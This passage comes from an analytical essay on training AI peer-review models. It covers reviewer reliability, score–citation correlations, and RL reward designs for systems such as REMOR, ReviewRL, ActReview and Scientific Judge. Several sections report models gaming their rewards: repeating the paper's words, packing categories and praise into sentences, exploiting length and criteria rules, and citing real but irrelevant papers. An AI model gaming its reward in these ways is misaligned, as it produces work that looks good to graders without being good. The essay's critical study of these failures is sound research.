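With ρ = 0.34 and four reviewers, the reliability of their average score is 1.36 / 2.02, or about 0.67. With ten reviewers, it would be 0.84. The correlation between a score and the underlying quality q is the square root of the score's reliability, so it is 0.58 for one reviewer and 0.82 for the average of four.

An imitator can therefore judge papers better than every reviewer it copied. A model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with q would rank papers better than a typical reviewer, though worse than a panel of four. It would misread some papers, but would avoid much of the noise in any one person's opinion.

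DeepReviewer has not reached that point. Its correlation with the reviewers' average at ICLR 2025 was 0.40. Dividing by 0.82 to allow for the noise in that average gives a correlation with q of about 0.49, below the single reviewer's 0.58. The reliability assumed here seems about right for ICLR. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between one reviewer's scores and the average of three others, and Huang and Zhou measured 0.445. The score predictor that Hoepner and colleagues trained on titles and abstracts also fell short of human consistency. However, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReviewGuard* that a model fine-tuned on reviews outperformed the reviewers, judged by later citations, on papers that a conference had first rejected.

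Reviewer noise also explains why a constant guess does so well when the test is average error. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1, with 0.34 from quality and 0.66 from noise, and the target is the average of three other reviewers. A human reviewer then has an expected squared error of 0.66 + 0.66/3 = 0.88, while the constant guess has 0.34 + 0.66/3 = 0.56. The constant guess has the lower error whenever reliability is below 0.5. Here its absolute error is about 20% smaller than the reviewer's, roughly CycleReviewer's advantage over a single human.

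The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that reviewers err independently, as *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) explicitly does in its model of ICLR scores. In practice, reviewers influence one another. Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement at ICLR falls by 9 to 10% after the rebuttal, and that reviewers move their scores towards the other reviewers' ratings.

In the 2014 experiment, after correcting for lenient and harsh reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the remaining variation in scores to opinions that only one reviewer held, which implies that a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.50. They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. But each committee averaged the scores of at least three reviewers, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the correlation should have been about 0.75. Reviewers on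 the same committee apparently agreed with one another more than they would have with reviewers outside it. Huang works backwards from the 2021 committees and gets a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if each had three.

### Errors that reviewers share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers. If reviewers as a group undervalue some kinds of paper, the score becomes

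sᵢⱼ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where bᵢ is the shared error. The average over any number of reviewers tends towards qᵢ + bᵢ, and so does a model trained on their scores. Reliability doesn't reveal the problem, because it counts shared error as quality. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references. They would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

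Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because they keep any one type of paper from being rejected every time. Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere and hope for reviewers with different views. Resubmitting would help much less if every conference used the same reviewer model.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are too cautious about unusual work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR scores with a measure of how disruptive each paper later proved. Reviewers showed no strong bias against disruptive papers, but they didn't recognise them either. The correlation between average score and disruptiveness was practically zero, and rejected papers were only slightly more likely than accepted ones to be among the most disruptive tenth (10.3% against 9.5%).

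Citation studies suggest that important papers divide reviewers. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that highly cited ICLR submissions were more likely to have widely differing scores. Xie, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, likewise found that ICLR papers with inconsistent reviews received more citations. If some reviewers champion a paper that others dislike, averaging their scores offsets part of the critics' caution.

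But averaging also hides disagreement among reviewers. Scores of 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the same average as 5, 5, 6 and 6, so a model trained to predict averages learns to treat the two papers alike, even though the first may be more likely to become influential.

*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) found that among accepted papers, the most cited had drawn stronger criticism and needed more revision. This could mean that reviewers resist important work, or that demanding reviews improve it. The study covers only accepted papers, so it can't show how many good ones were rejected.

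There is clearer evidence of differences between whole research areas. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18% to 46% across topics, and a paper's topic helped predict whether it was accepted even after accounting for its score and year. According to the study, papers with equal scores need not be equally good, so some of these differences may be justified. But if reviewers in one area are simply harsher, adding more of them won't correct the bias, and a model trained to imitate them will learn to be harsh towards that area too.

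### Do review scores predict citations?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have compared reviewers' scores with later citations. Cortes and Lawrence did this seven years after the 2014 conference, for the 414 accepted papers and the 680 rejected ones they could trace. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) made the same comparison for ICLR 2020, and Hoepner and colleagues made it for accepted papers from several years.

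| Source | Papers | Correlation of scores with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 0.22 |
| *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* | ICLR 2020, all | 0.46 |
| *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* | ICLR 2020, accepted posters | 0.17 |
| *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* | ICLR 2020, rejected or retracted | 0.22 |
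| Hoepner and colleagues | ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 0.15 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 0.09 to 0.10 |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Xie and colleagues find a positive but modest relationship between scores and citations at ICLR and conclude that the two are not interchangeable.

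Correlations within accepted papers are bound to look weak, however. Acceptance depends largely on the score, so accepted papers have similar scores, and small differences between them can't explain much of the large variation in citations. If r is the correlation among all submissions and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction u of its original size, the correlation among the selected papers is

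r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, u is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. Given the correlation of 0.46 across all ICLR 2020 submissions, the formula gives 0.25 for accepted papers and 0.35 for rejected ones. The measured correlations are lower, at 0.17 and 0.22. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* attributes most of the overall correlation to publicity, since high scores get papers into the conference and the conference brings them citations. Both effects are probably real, with selection lowering the correlation within each group and publicity raising it across all submissions.

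The same formula accounts for part of the 2014 contrast between rejected and accepted papers. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers corresponds to about 0.30 among all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence measured 0.05 among accepted papers, with a standard error of 0.05. Reviewers may have been worse at ranking good papers than poor ones, but the evidence is only moderate.

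One recent result is more favourable to reviewers. Huang and Zhou ranked 126 ICLR papers by their human reviewers' scores, and the top ten included five of the 13 most cited papers, whereas a random ten would include about one. The sample is small and leaves out submissions that never appeared in public.

Conferences ask reviewers to judge more than a paper's likely impact, so a weak link between their scores and citations is not necessarily a failure. In 2014, NeurIPS instructed reviewers to consider technical soundness, clarity and originality as well as significance. It also told them to record potential impact separately from the overall score, noting that a technically strong paper might be unlikely to generate much follow-up research. Citation counts also don't measure how well reviewers keep false theorems from being published, which is a large part of their job.

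This defence is limited, because the 2014 reviewers' answers to the separate question about impact had a correlation of only 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation, 0.25, perhaps because reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers and such papers are also cited more.

Citations are partly predictable. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers. Among accepted papers, the ones that authors ranked highest later averaged 27.4 citations, and the ones they ranked lowest averaged 13.8. Sorting the same authors' papers by review score gave a smaller, statistically insignificant gap of 25.6 against 17.6. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first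 choice but had a review score of only 5. Authors know things about their work that are hard to learn from the manuscript, and a model that reads only the manuscript lacks that knowledge, just as reviewers do.

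## What does reinforcement learning add when reviewers remain the standard?

Imitation trains a model to reproduce everything a reviewer wrote, including polite filler. With reinforcement learning (RL), developers can instead choose what they want from a review, such as concrete suggestions or a score close to the reviewers' average, and reward only that. The standard can still come from peer review. In 2025 and 2026, at least six systems for writing reviews used RL, and none learned from citations or any other signal from the wider community. Their rewards came from reviewers' scores and texts, authors' replies to reviewers, people's votes on which review was better, and grades that language models gave the reviews.

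### REMOR: rewarding what a review contains

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) started with 16,800 ICLR reviews written between 2017 and 2020. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add a written train of thought to the reviews, since reviewers don't publish theirs. They then kept the tenth of the examples that scored highest on their reward, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on them, and continued training with GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

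The reward relies on a classifier that checks each sentence of a review for eight kinds of content: criticism, examples, importance, methods, praise, presentation, results and suggestions. The score for each kind is the share of sentences that contain it. A ninth score, METEOR, measures how far the review's wording overlaps with the paper's, as a stand-in for relevance. The reward is a weighted sum,

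R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is one of the nine scores and the weights w add up to nine. One model, REMOR-U, gives every score a weight of 1. The other, REMOR-H, uses weights fitted to human preferences.

The fitting used 130 votes in which people compared two reviews of the same paper. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a voter prefers review A to review B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

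and fitting means finding the weights that best predict the votes. This gave criticism a weight of −0.20 and examples −0.74, so, other things being equal, voters seemed to prefer reviews with less of both. Taechoyotin and Acuna considered negative weights senseless and switched to a version that allows for ties and forbids them. After rescaling, METEOR received 8.67 of the nine points, suggestions 0.16, importance 0.11, and everything else 0.01 each. METEOR values are tiny (0.026 for the average human review), so part of that weight only compensates for scale. Even so, word overlap supplies about 80% of an average human review's reward.

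| | Reward with equal weights | Reward with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| Model before training | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| After SFT | 2.35 | 0.28 |
| After RL on that reward | 3.88 | 0.67 |

By these numbers, reviews from RL-trained models scored more than twice as high as human reviews, but nobody asked people to compare them. REMOR-H, the model whose reward weights were fitted to human preferences, was the worse reviewer. Taechoyotin and Acuna read the reviews themselves and found REMOR-H's long, redundant and hard to follow. They blamed METEOR, the part of the reward that measures word overlap with the paper. Among existing reviews, one that uses more of the paper's words is probably more specific, so overlap helps to predict people's votes. But when training rewards overlap directly, the model can increase it by repeating the paper.

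REMOR-U has a similar problem. Summing the eight content scores gives an average of 3.8 kinds of content per sentence for REMOR-U, compared with 1.6 for human reviews. The model learned to cover more categories per sentence, which even a short remark like "well written, but the tables are dense" can do. Taechoyotin and Acuna had set out to fix AI reviewers' habit of overpraising, but they gave praise the same weight as criticism. The share of sentences with criticism rose from 23% after SFT to 31% after RL, while the share with praise rose from 26% to 61%. Human reviewers praise in 13% of their sentences.

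### Rewarding agreement with the reviewers' scores

A classifier that detects criticism can't tell whether the criticism is right. Reviewers' scores offer a firmer target, because a model can match them on new papers only by judging those papers somewhat as the reviewers did. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used such a target for half of their reward:

reward for the score = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

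Here, s is the reviewers' average, ŝ is the model's score and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two scores move apart. The model loses points for leaving out required parts of the review. The other half of the reward comes from Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that compares the generated review with a reference and outputs 1 if it picks the generated one and 0 if not. Language models wrote or edited these references, which summarize human reviews.

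Both parts of the reward mattered. With the score reward alone, the reviews stayed generic, and a separate grading model rated their analytical depth at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.99 after SFT. Adding the comparison with a reference raised the rating to 4.18. RL also reduced the mean squared error of the predicted scores from 2.83 to 2.59 and raised their Spearman correlation with the reviewers' ratings from 0.34 to 0.63.

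This improvement in ranking is the best evidence in the paper, since it is measured against real reviewers' ratings of 472 papers that the model had not seen. But 0.63 does not mean that ReviewRL outperforms a human reviewer, whose scores correlate at about 0.45 with those of colleagues, because Zeng and colleagues chose test papers with ratings spread evenly over the scale. Their test therefore has far more very good and very bad papers than a conference receives, and these are easier to rank. The small version of DeepReviewer scores 0.54 on this test, while the larger one scored only 0.40 on ordinary ICLR 2025 papers.

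ProReviewer also rewards agreement with the average score, but it changes how the model reads the paper. Fang and colleagues give the model the table of contents and let it choose at each step whether to read a section, search for a passage or finish. As it reads, the model updates a log of the paper's claims, open questions and its own notes. For example, it can mark an introduction's claim of robustness across domains as weak if the experiments cover only one domain. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

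For the SFT stage, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model received papers together with human reviews and reconstructed an investigation that could have led to each review. RL then added four rewards:

- **Valid actions:** a penalty for every step with a formatting error, an impossible request, a reference to a missing log entry, or an attempt to finish before reading all the main sections.
- **Completeness:** a quarter of a point each for a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score.
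- **Content:** a grade from another language model for technical depth and for pointing to specific parts of the paper.
- **Score:** 1 − |ŝ − s̄| / 9, where s̄ is the reviewers' average.

Training starts without the content reward, which then enters with twice the weight of the others.

The score reward falls by only 0.11 for each additional point of error. If ratings vary as much as they did in OpenReviewer's test, a model that gave every paper the average score would get a reward of about 0.89. ProReviewer gets 0.88 and the retrained imitation models get 0.84 or 0.85, so the model described as "better aligned with human scores" does roughly as well as one that always predicts the average.

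More than half of ProReviewer's gain over its SFT version came from following the required review format more often. RL raised the average over five measures of quality from 0.19 to 0.57, but it also raised the share of reviews in the required format from 29% to 99%. Among reviews that followed the format, the average rose from 0.43 to 0.58. When Fang and colleagues gave the same procedure to the 397-billion-parameter model as a prompt, it reached 0.60 without further training.

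### Learning from the authors' replies

Reviewers often name a problem without explaining how to fix it, but the authors' rebuttal may contain the fix. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired about 40,000 weaknesses from reviews with the replies that addressed them. GPT-5.4 turned each pair into a short diagnosis and a set of suggestions, written as if the reviewer had thought of them at the start. The model learns to produce this advice when given only the paper.

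After SFT on 90% of the examples, Ma and colleagues used the rest for RL. For each weakness, GPT-5.4 wrote a scoring guide, or rubric, based on a human-written reference, one it wrote itself and several attempts by the SFT model. The attempts show how the model typically fails, so the rubric can penalise those failures. An answer that breaks a hard rule gets no reward. Otherwise, its reward is a weighted score over softer criteria, graded mostly by GPT-5.4.

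The standard here comes from three sources. A reviewer raises the objection, the author proposes a remedy, and GPT-5.4 determines what a good version of both would look like.

The specific rubrics made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored the SFT model's suggestions at 62.8 for overall quality. RL with one general rubric for all papers lowered this to 61.0, RL with direct grades and no rubric raised it to 68.7, and RL with individual rubrics raised it to 73.4. An unnecessary experiment can easily satisfy a general rule such as "suggest a concrete experiment", but this is much harder when the rubric specifies the missing comparison. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the training examples and the rubrics, supplied most of the reward and then graded the result, so some of the improvement may be a closer match to what GPT-5.4 scores highly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

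### Why most of them begin with imitation

RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. Suppose a review earns a reward of 1 if it meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO samples eight reviews per paper. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, all eight fail for 92% of papers, and the model learns nothing from those. If it succeeds 29% of the time, all eight fail for only 6%.

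Scores also caused difficulty when Zeng and colleagues started RL without SFT, because the model came to rate almost every paper around 6. That rating is often close, since a large share of the papers in their training data have average ratings between 5 and 6, and a model that always gives it produces no better or worse ratings to learn from. Oversampling papers with extreme ratings helped only partly. SFT on varied reviews got the model to use the whole scale, and RL could then teach it when to use each part.

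Imitation can also damage abilities a model already has. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, wanted their reviewer to search the literature, but published reviews don't record the searches behind them. They expected SFT on such reviews to make the model stop searching, so they started RL directly from Qwen3-30B, which was already trained to reason and use tools. It met nearly all the formatting requirements before any RL, which removed much of the usual need for SFT. REM-CTX, a later system from the REMOR researchers, also seems to start RL directly from Qwen3-8B. The supervised stage may become less common as starting models improve.

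### Rewards that a model can exploit

InternReviewer's main reward is the similarity between its review and a human review of the same paper, as measured by another model. Its other rewards follow fixed rules. A review gains half a point if it has between 2,000 and 10,000 characters and loses half a point otherwise. The rules also require the model to search but limit how much, and a review loses a full point if it includes even one reference that the model's searches did not return.

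The rewards for format and for searching both reached their maximum within about 100 training steps. The reward for avoiding invented references rose more slowly, from an average of −0.82 before training to 0.86 on test papers. This is a real gain in honesty, because the search log records whether the model found the paper it cites. But the log doesn't record whether the paper is relevant, so a model can still earn the reward by citing a real paper that is unhelpful.

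Such rewards often include length limits to stop models from exploiting them. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a model to grade scientific texts. One of its tasks was to grade the usefulness of reviews, with human ratings as the correct answers. In early experiments, models exploited the reward by writing only about the scoring criteria, and some also kept writing until they hit the maximum length. The reward was 1.5 for the right grade and 0.5 for any other permitted grade, so a model could earn something without engaging with the text. Şahinuç and colleagues added a penalty for answers close to the minimum or maximum length.

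Rewards for agreement can discourage criticism. For Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, the reviewer receives machine-written descriptions of the paper's figures and a machine-written assessment of its novelty. The extra reward is

sentences that agree with the assessment / sentences that discuss its subject

and it is zero if the review never mentions the subject. One safe sentence about novelty is enough for full marks, and a reviewer who has good reason to reject the assessment loses reward for saying so. During training, criticism was the only one of the nine qualities that declined. The reward may not even have had its intended effect. Agreement with the novelty assessments was 0.56 with both extra rewards and 0.58 with neither, although Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that each reward steered the model as planned.

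RL can also reduce a quality that the reward covers poorly. After RL, ActReview's diagnoses were closer in meaning to the references, and the model produced fewer per weakness (1.24 instead of 1.74), close to the references' 1.37. But the measured specificity of its diagnoses fell from 0.96 to 0.57. Ma and colleagues list specificity among the improvements, although their own results table shows this drop.

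### Do people prefer the reviews after RL?

Most human evaluations compare the finished system with other groups' systems. Five experienced reviewers judged pairs of reviews for 50 papers without knowing their source, and preferred ProReviewer to every rival on three of four criteria. Annotators preferred ActReview's suggestions to DeepReviewer's 72% of the time and to GPT-5.1's 57% of the time, counting ties as half. ActReview only matched GPT-5.1 on the technical accuracy of its diagnoses. None of these comparisons included the SFT version of the same model, so they can't separate the effect of RL from the effects of better data or a better way of reading the paper.

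Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReviewRL on the same base model and papers as their DeepReview baseline, which uses only SFT, and trained it with ProReviewer's rewards. ReviewRL's supervised stage resembles DeepReview, so comparing the two gives a rough, indirect estimate of what RL adds. The human judgements yield a strength rating for each system, which we can use to calculate how often people would prefer one to the other.

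| Criterion | Part of the reward? | Grade from language models, DeepReview | Grade from language models, ReviewRL | Estimated share of people preferring ReviewRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to specific parts of the paper | Yes | 0.22 | 0.51 | 70% |
| Technical depth | Yes | 0.23 | 0.36 | 51% |
| Supports its claims | No | 0.13 | 0.38 | 59% |
| Gives usable advice | No | 0.35 | 0.33 | 48% |

People seem to find the reviews more specific but not technically deeper, even though RL rewarded both qualities and language models gave the reviews higher scores on both. These estimates are rough because the evaluators compared ReviewRL only with ProReviewer, and the ratings have wide margins of error. Still, they suggest that a language model's grade for depth partly measures how technical a review sounds.

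The planted errors are a better test of substance, because no system was directly rewarded for finding them. DeepReview found 5% of them and the rebuilt ReviewRL found 17%, which suggests that RL did more than polish the text. ProReviewer found 27% with the same rewards, so its step-by-step reading apparently helped about as much as RL did. A language model decided which errors counted as found, and in a sample checked by people, about one in eight of its positive verdicts was wrong, which is too few to explain the gap between DeepReview and ReviewRL.

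InternReviewer offers the only direct human comparison before and after RL, though without an SFT stage. Annotators preferred its reviews to human-written ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the untrained Qwen model and 90% for GPT-5.2, also without special training. Su and colleagues call the 5-point improvement over Qwen meaningful. But all the win rates they report are multiples of 5%, which would be consistent with only 20 comparisons per system. If that was the sample size, the improvement amounts to one extra win.

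## How does a model learn a field's preferences from citations?

Tong and colleagues trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited of two papers. Its labels come entirely from citations, not from reviewers' opinions.

### From citations to labels

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations one would expect it to receive over an unlimited future. If cₜ(p) is the number of citations that paper p receives in period t after publication (its t-th year, say), the expected total after N periods is

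I_N(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + … + E[c_N(p)]

and the potential impact is the limit of this sum as N grows.

For some papers the sum never stops growing. A paper that gains ten citations a year forever and one that gains eight a year both end up with infinitely many. Tong and colleagues therefore compare the running totals. Paper a has more potential impact than paper b if

lim (N → ∞) [I_N(a) − I_N(b)] > 0

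In the example, the difference grows by two every year, so the first paper wins. The comparison can fail if two papers overtake each other forever, but this hardly matters in practice.

The labels are much cruder than this definition. Nobody can observe an expected value or count all future citations, so training uses the citations each paper had received by the end of 2025. That covers 15 years for a paper from 2010 but only about one year for a paper from late 2024, so the label for a recent pair mostly records which paper gained citations faster.

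### How Tong and colleagues built the pairs

Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and some fields cite far more than others, so a model trained on raw citation counts could do well by learning which papers are old and which fields are large. To avoid this, Tong and colleagues pair papers that appeared at a similar time in the same arXiv subcategory, such as computer vision or quantum physics.

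They started with the records of 2.9 million arXiv papers, found citation counts for 2.3 million, and kept the 2.1 million published through 2024 for training. Two papers can form a pair only if the gap between their citation counts is large enough:

c_high − c_low ≥ 8 and (c_high − c_low) / c_high ≥ 0.3

A pair of papers with 10 and 2 citations qualifies, but a pair with 12 and 5 doesn't, because the gap is only seven. A pair with 100 and 75 is also excluded, because the gap is only 25% of the larger count. These rules remove pairs in which luck could easily have decided which paper was cited more. They also mean that a paper with fewer than eight citations can only be the less-cited paper in a pair, so the model is never trained to choose between two rarely cited papers.

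The resulting collection, which Tong and colleagues call SciJudgeBench, includes 720,341 training pairs. About 83% of the pairs are from physics, 10% from computer science and 4% from mathematics. The remaining 2% come from economics, statistics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns mostly from what physicists cite, although it is described as learning the taste of the scientific community.

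The matching is also fairly loose. In the paper's examples, the two papers in a pair were published between one day and more than ten months apart, and papers in the same subcategory can be about very different things. One pair from January 2025 consists of Kimi k1.5, a report on a large language model, and a paper on a formally verified method for learning trajectories. Anyone who followed the field that year could pick the more cited paper without knowing whether either was any good.

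### What the model has to answer

The model receives both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, along with the current date. Training goes through the data once, and the model writes eight answers for each pair, nearly 5.8 million in total. Each answer ends in A or B and earns a reward only if that letter is correct. Training the larger models took 128 GPUs.

Scientific Judge is prompted to pick the paper that "has a higher citation count", rather than the one that is better, more original or more likely to be correct. It should therefore consider anything that attracts citations, and it does. When it compared Google's report on Gemini 2.5 with a paper on extracting structured information from text, it described the Google report as looking like a product announcement and the other paper as a strong research contribution. It then correctly chose Google's report, citing its "brand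 power, scope, and immediate impact".

Other researchers who use Scientific Judge can easily forget that it predicts citations. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a system that writes research proposals, and uses the 30-billion-parameter version of the model to evaluate their quality. The model compares each generated proposal with one reconstructed from a US National Science Foundation grant. But its task in the prompt is still to predict which proposal will have the higher citation count across its eventual papers, so a proposal wins when the model forecasts more citations for papers that nobody has written yet.

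### Scoring each pair twice

When comparing two options, language models often favour one because of its position. To keep this bias from inflating the results, Tong and colleagues show the model every test pair in both orders and give credit only if it picks the right paper both times.

In one example, the four-billion-parameter Scientific Judge compared a benchmark for continual learning with an overview of YOLOv11, a popular object-detection model. It first chose the YOLOv11 paper, correctly, and gave a long, sensible explanation. When the order of the papers was reversed, it chose the benchmark. It had picked the second paper both times, so it scored zero.

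The rule changes what counts as a bad score. If the model saw each pair only once, each of the three strategies below would be right half the time while ignoring everything that matters about the papers.

| How the model answers | Correct when it sees one order | Score under the two-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer abstract, if length has nothing to do with citations | 50% | 50% |

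A model can therefore climb from 0 to 50% just by becoming consistent, without learning anything about research. In an earlier version of the paper, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 7.0% to 72.1%. Up to 43 of those 65 points could come from losing its position bias. The other 22 or so are better evidence of learning, because consistency alone can't take a model past 50%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 36.8% to only 57.3%, so it may have learned little besides consistency.

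Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to weaken a position bias. Suppose a model answers A seven times out of eight, regardless of what it has read. When A is correct, GRPO gives each A an advantage of +0.38 and the one B an advantage of −2.65. When B is correct, the signs reverse. If the two letters are correct equally often, these effects on the habit cancel out. But a tendency to favour papers on widely used methods is rewarded whether such a paper comes first or second, so it keeps growing until it outweighs the habit.

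Position bias also complicates the results for larger models. If order decides the answer for a share b of the pairs, and the model judges the rest by their content with accuracy a, its score is

score = (1 − b) × a

A score of 69.7%, for example, could come from a model that chooses by the order of the papers in 15% of pairs and is right on 82% of the rest. Removing the order bias would raise its score to 82% with no improvement in judgement. The combined score can't show how much of a gain came from reducing this bias.

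This score is also not comparable with ordinary accuracy. In the earlier version, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 72.7% and 75.7% under the two-order rule. When Tong and colleagues had the three models vote, showing each model the pair in one random order, the majority was right 84.4% of the time. The difference probably comes from both the voting and the more lenient scoring.

### How well does it predict citations?

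The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers, and none of those papers appear in the training data. In the revised version of the paper, training raised Qwen3-30B's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model not specifically trained for this task, scored 81.6% and still did better than the trained Qwen3-30B in computer science.

Scientific Judge's lead of 1.1 points amounts to 11 pairs, which is too few to show that it is better than GPT-5.4. The choice of pairs alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points. Because both models answered the same pairs, the significance of the lead depends on how many pairs exactly one of them got right. If there were 150 such pairs, chance would typically produce a gap of about 12. An 11-pair lead would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only if there were no more than about 31 such pairs, for example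 21 that only Scientific Judge got right and 10 that only GPT-5.4 did. The models almost certainly disagree more often than that, since they are very different and each failed on more than 170 pairs.

A tie is a respectable result for a fairly small open model. The model's small size makes large numbers of comparisons affordable, which matters if the judge is to provide rewards for another model. But the tie doesn't support the claim that learning from community feedback gives a model better judgement than the best general-purpose models have.

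The test pairs are also easier to judge than the training pairs. A test pair needs a gap of at least 32 citations and 50%, so a pair with 60 and 40 citations can appear in training but is too close for the test. Wider gaps make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove the close comparisons that a funder or research group mostly faces when choosing among several sensible projects. The score of 82.7% therefore overstates how often Scientific Judge would be right about two randomly chosen papers from the same field.

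The web page for the released four-billion-parameter model, OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, breaks down the same test by field. The page's percentages correspond to 340 pairs from physics, 248 from computer science, 204 from mathematics and 208 from other fields.

| Field | Share of training pairs | Share of test pairs | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 83% | 34% | 51.8% | 74.1% |
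| Computer science | 10% | 25% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 20% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| Other fields | 2% | 21% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 58.1% | 77.3% |

Physics supplies most of the training pairs but has the lowest score both before and after training. The model improved almost as much in the other fields, which had only 2% of the pairs. Much of what it learns therefore seems to apply to any field, though that would include learning to choose the same paper regardless of which one is shown first.

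More data and larger models both helped. In the earlier version, each doubling of the number of training pairs added about the same number of points to the score. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 72.1% with 1.5 billion parameters to 83.7% with 32 billion. The choice of base model mattered at least as much as its size, since Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.9%, nearly 20 points more than the slightly larger Llama model after the same training. Training on citations did little damage to other abilities. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by an average of 0.2 points.

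### Prediction or memory?

A language model may not need to predict how an older paper will be received, because its training text may already include that information. When Scientific Judge compared a new algorithm for three-dimensional data with Open3D, a software library for processing such data, it wrote that Open3D had more than 10,000 citations on Google Scholar. When it compared two particle-physics papers from 2010, it wrote that one paper's method had become a standard tool. Neither claim could have come from an abstract written when the paper was new, so the model must have either learned them during its original training or invented them.

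Tests on papers that appeared after that training are therefore more informative. Scientific Judge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, slightly higher than on the main test. Tong and colleagues separately examined 194 pairs from September to December 2025. Both Qwen3 base models were released before then, so they cannot have been trained on these papers. On these pairs, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.6% to 81.4% and the four-billion-parameter model from 68.6% to 80.4%. With so few pairs, each score could easily be off by three points or more, but an improvement of about 12 points in both models is hard to attribute to chance or memorization.

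Testing the model on 2025 papers is still not quite a forecast. The training papers date from 2024 or earlier, but their citation counts include citations made during 2025. The model therefore learns which kinds of 2024 paper researchers were citing in 2025, which helps it a great deal in guessing which 2025 papers they would cite. A real forecast would count only citations made before the first test paper appeared. The results show that Scientific Judge can apply current preferences to new papers, but not that it can anticipate a change in those preferences, which is arguably what distinguishes a researcher with exceptional taste.

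An outside test of Scientific Judge was less encouraging. In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 arXiv papers on time-series forecasting, sparse attention and image generation, and asked models to rank newly published ones by their eventual impact. They measured impact by adding the logarithms of a paper's citations, influential citations, GitHub stars and Altmetric score, which reflects attention in the news and on social media. They describe the correlations between this measure and the rankings by Scientific Judge and frontier language models as "highly volatile".

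Their test is harder because it ranks all the papers, including those with nearly equal impact, and because knowing that a topic is fashionable helps a model little within that narrow topic. Models must also predict something other than citations, which puts Scientific Judge at a disadvantage. Ding and colleagues were promoting a rival system, which tracks where each topic is heading and reached a correlation above 0.5. That system also benefits from late labels, because the impact scores of its training papers include attention received up to the end of the study.

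### Transfer to other fields and other measures

Tong and colleagues take success outside the training conditions as evidence that the model has learned something general about scientific value. The table shows the revised paper's results for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Which paper counts as better | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The one with more citations | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | The one with more citations | 83.1% |
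| Main test, after training on computer science only | The one with more citations | 76.4% |
| Papers with different Altmetric scores | The one with the higher Altmetric score | 86.3% |
| ICLR submissions | The one that reviewers rated higher | 88.5% |

Trained on only the computer-science pairs, about a tenth of the data, the model achieved roughly half of the full improvement. Some of this improvement must be real transfer, but learning the task's format and answering consistently would also raise scores in every field. The transfer may also be uneven. In the earlier version, training on computer science alone lowered the same model's score in mathematics from 70.5% to 63.9%.

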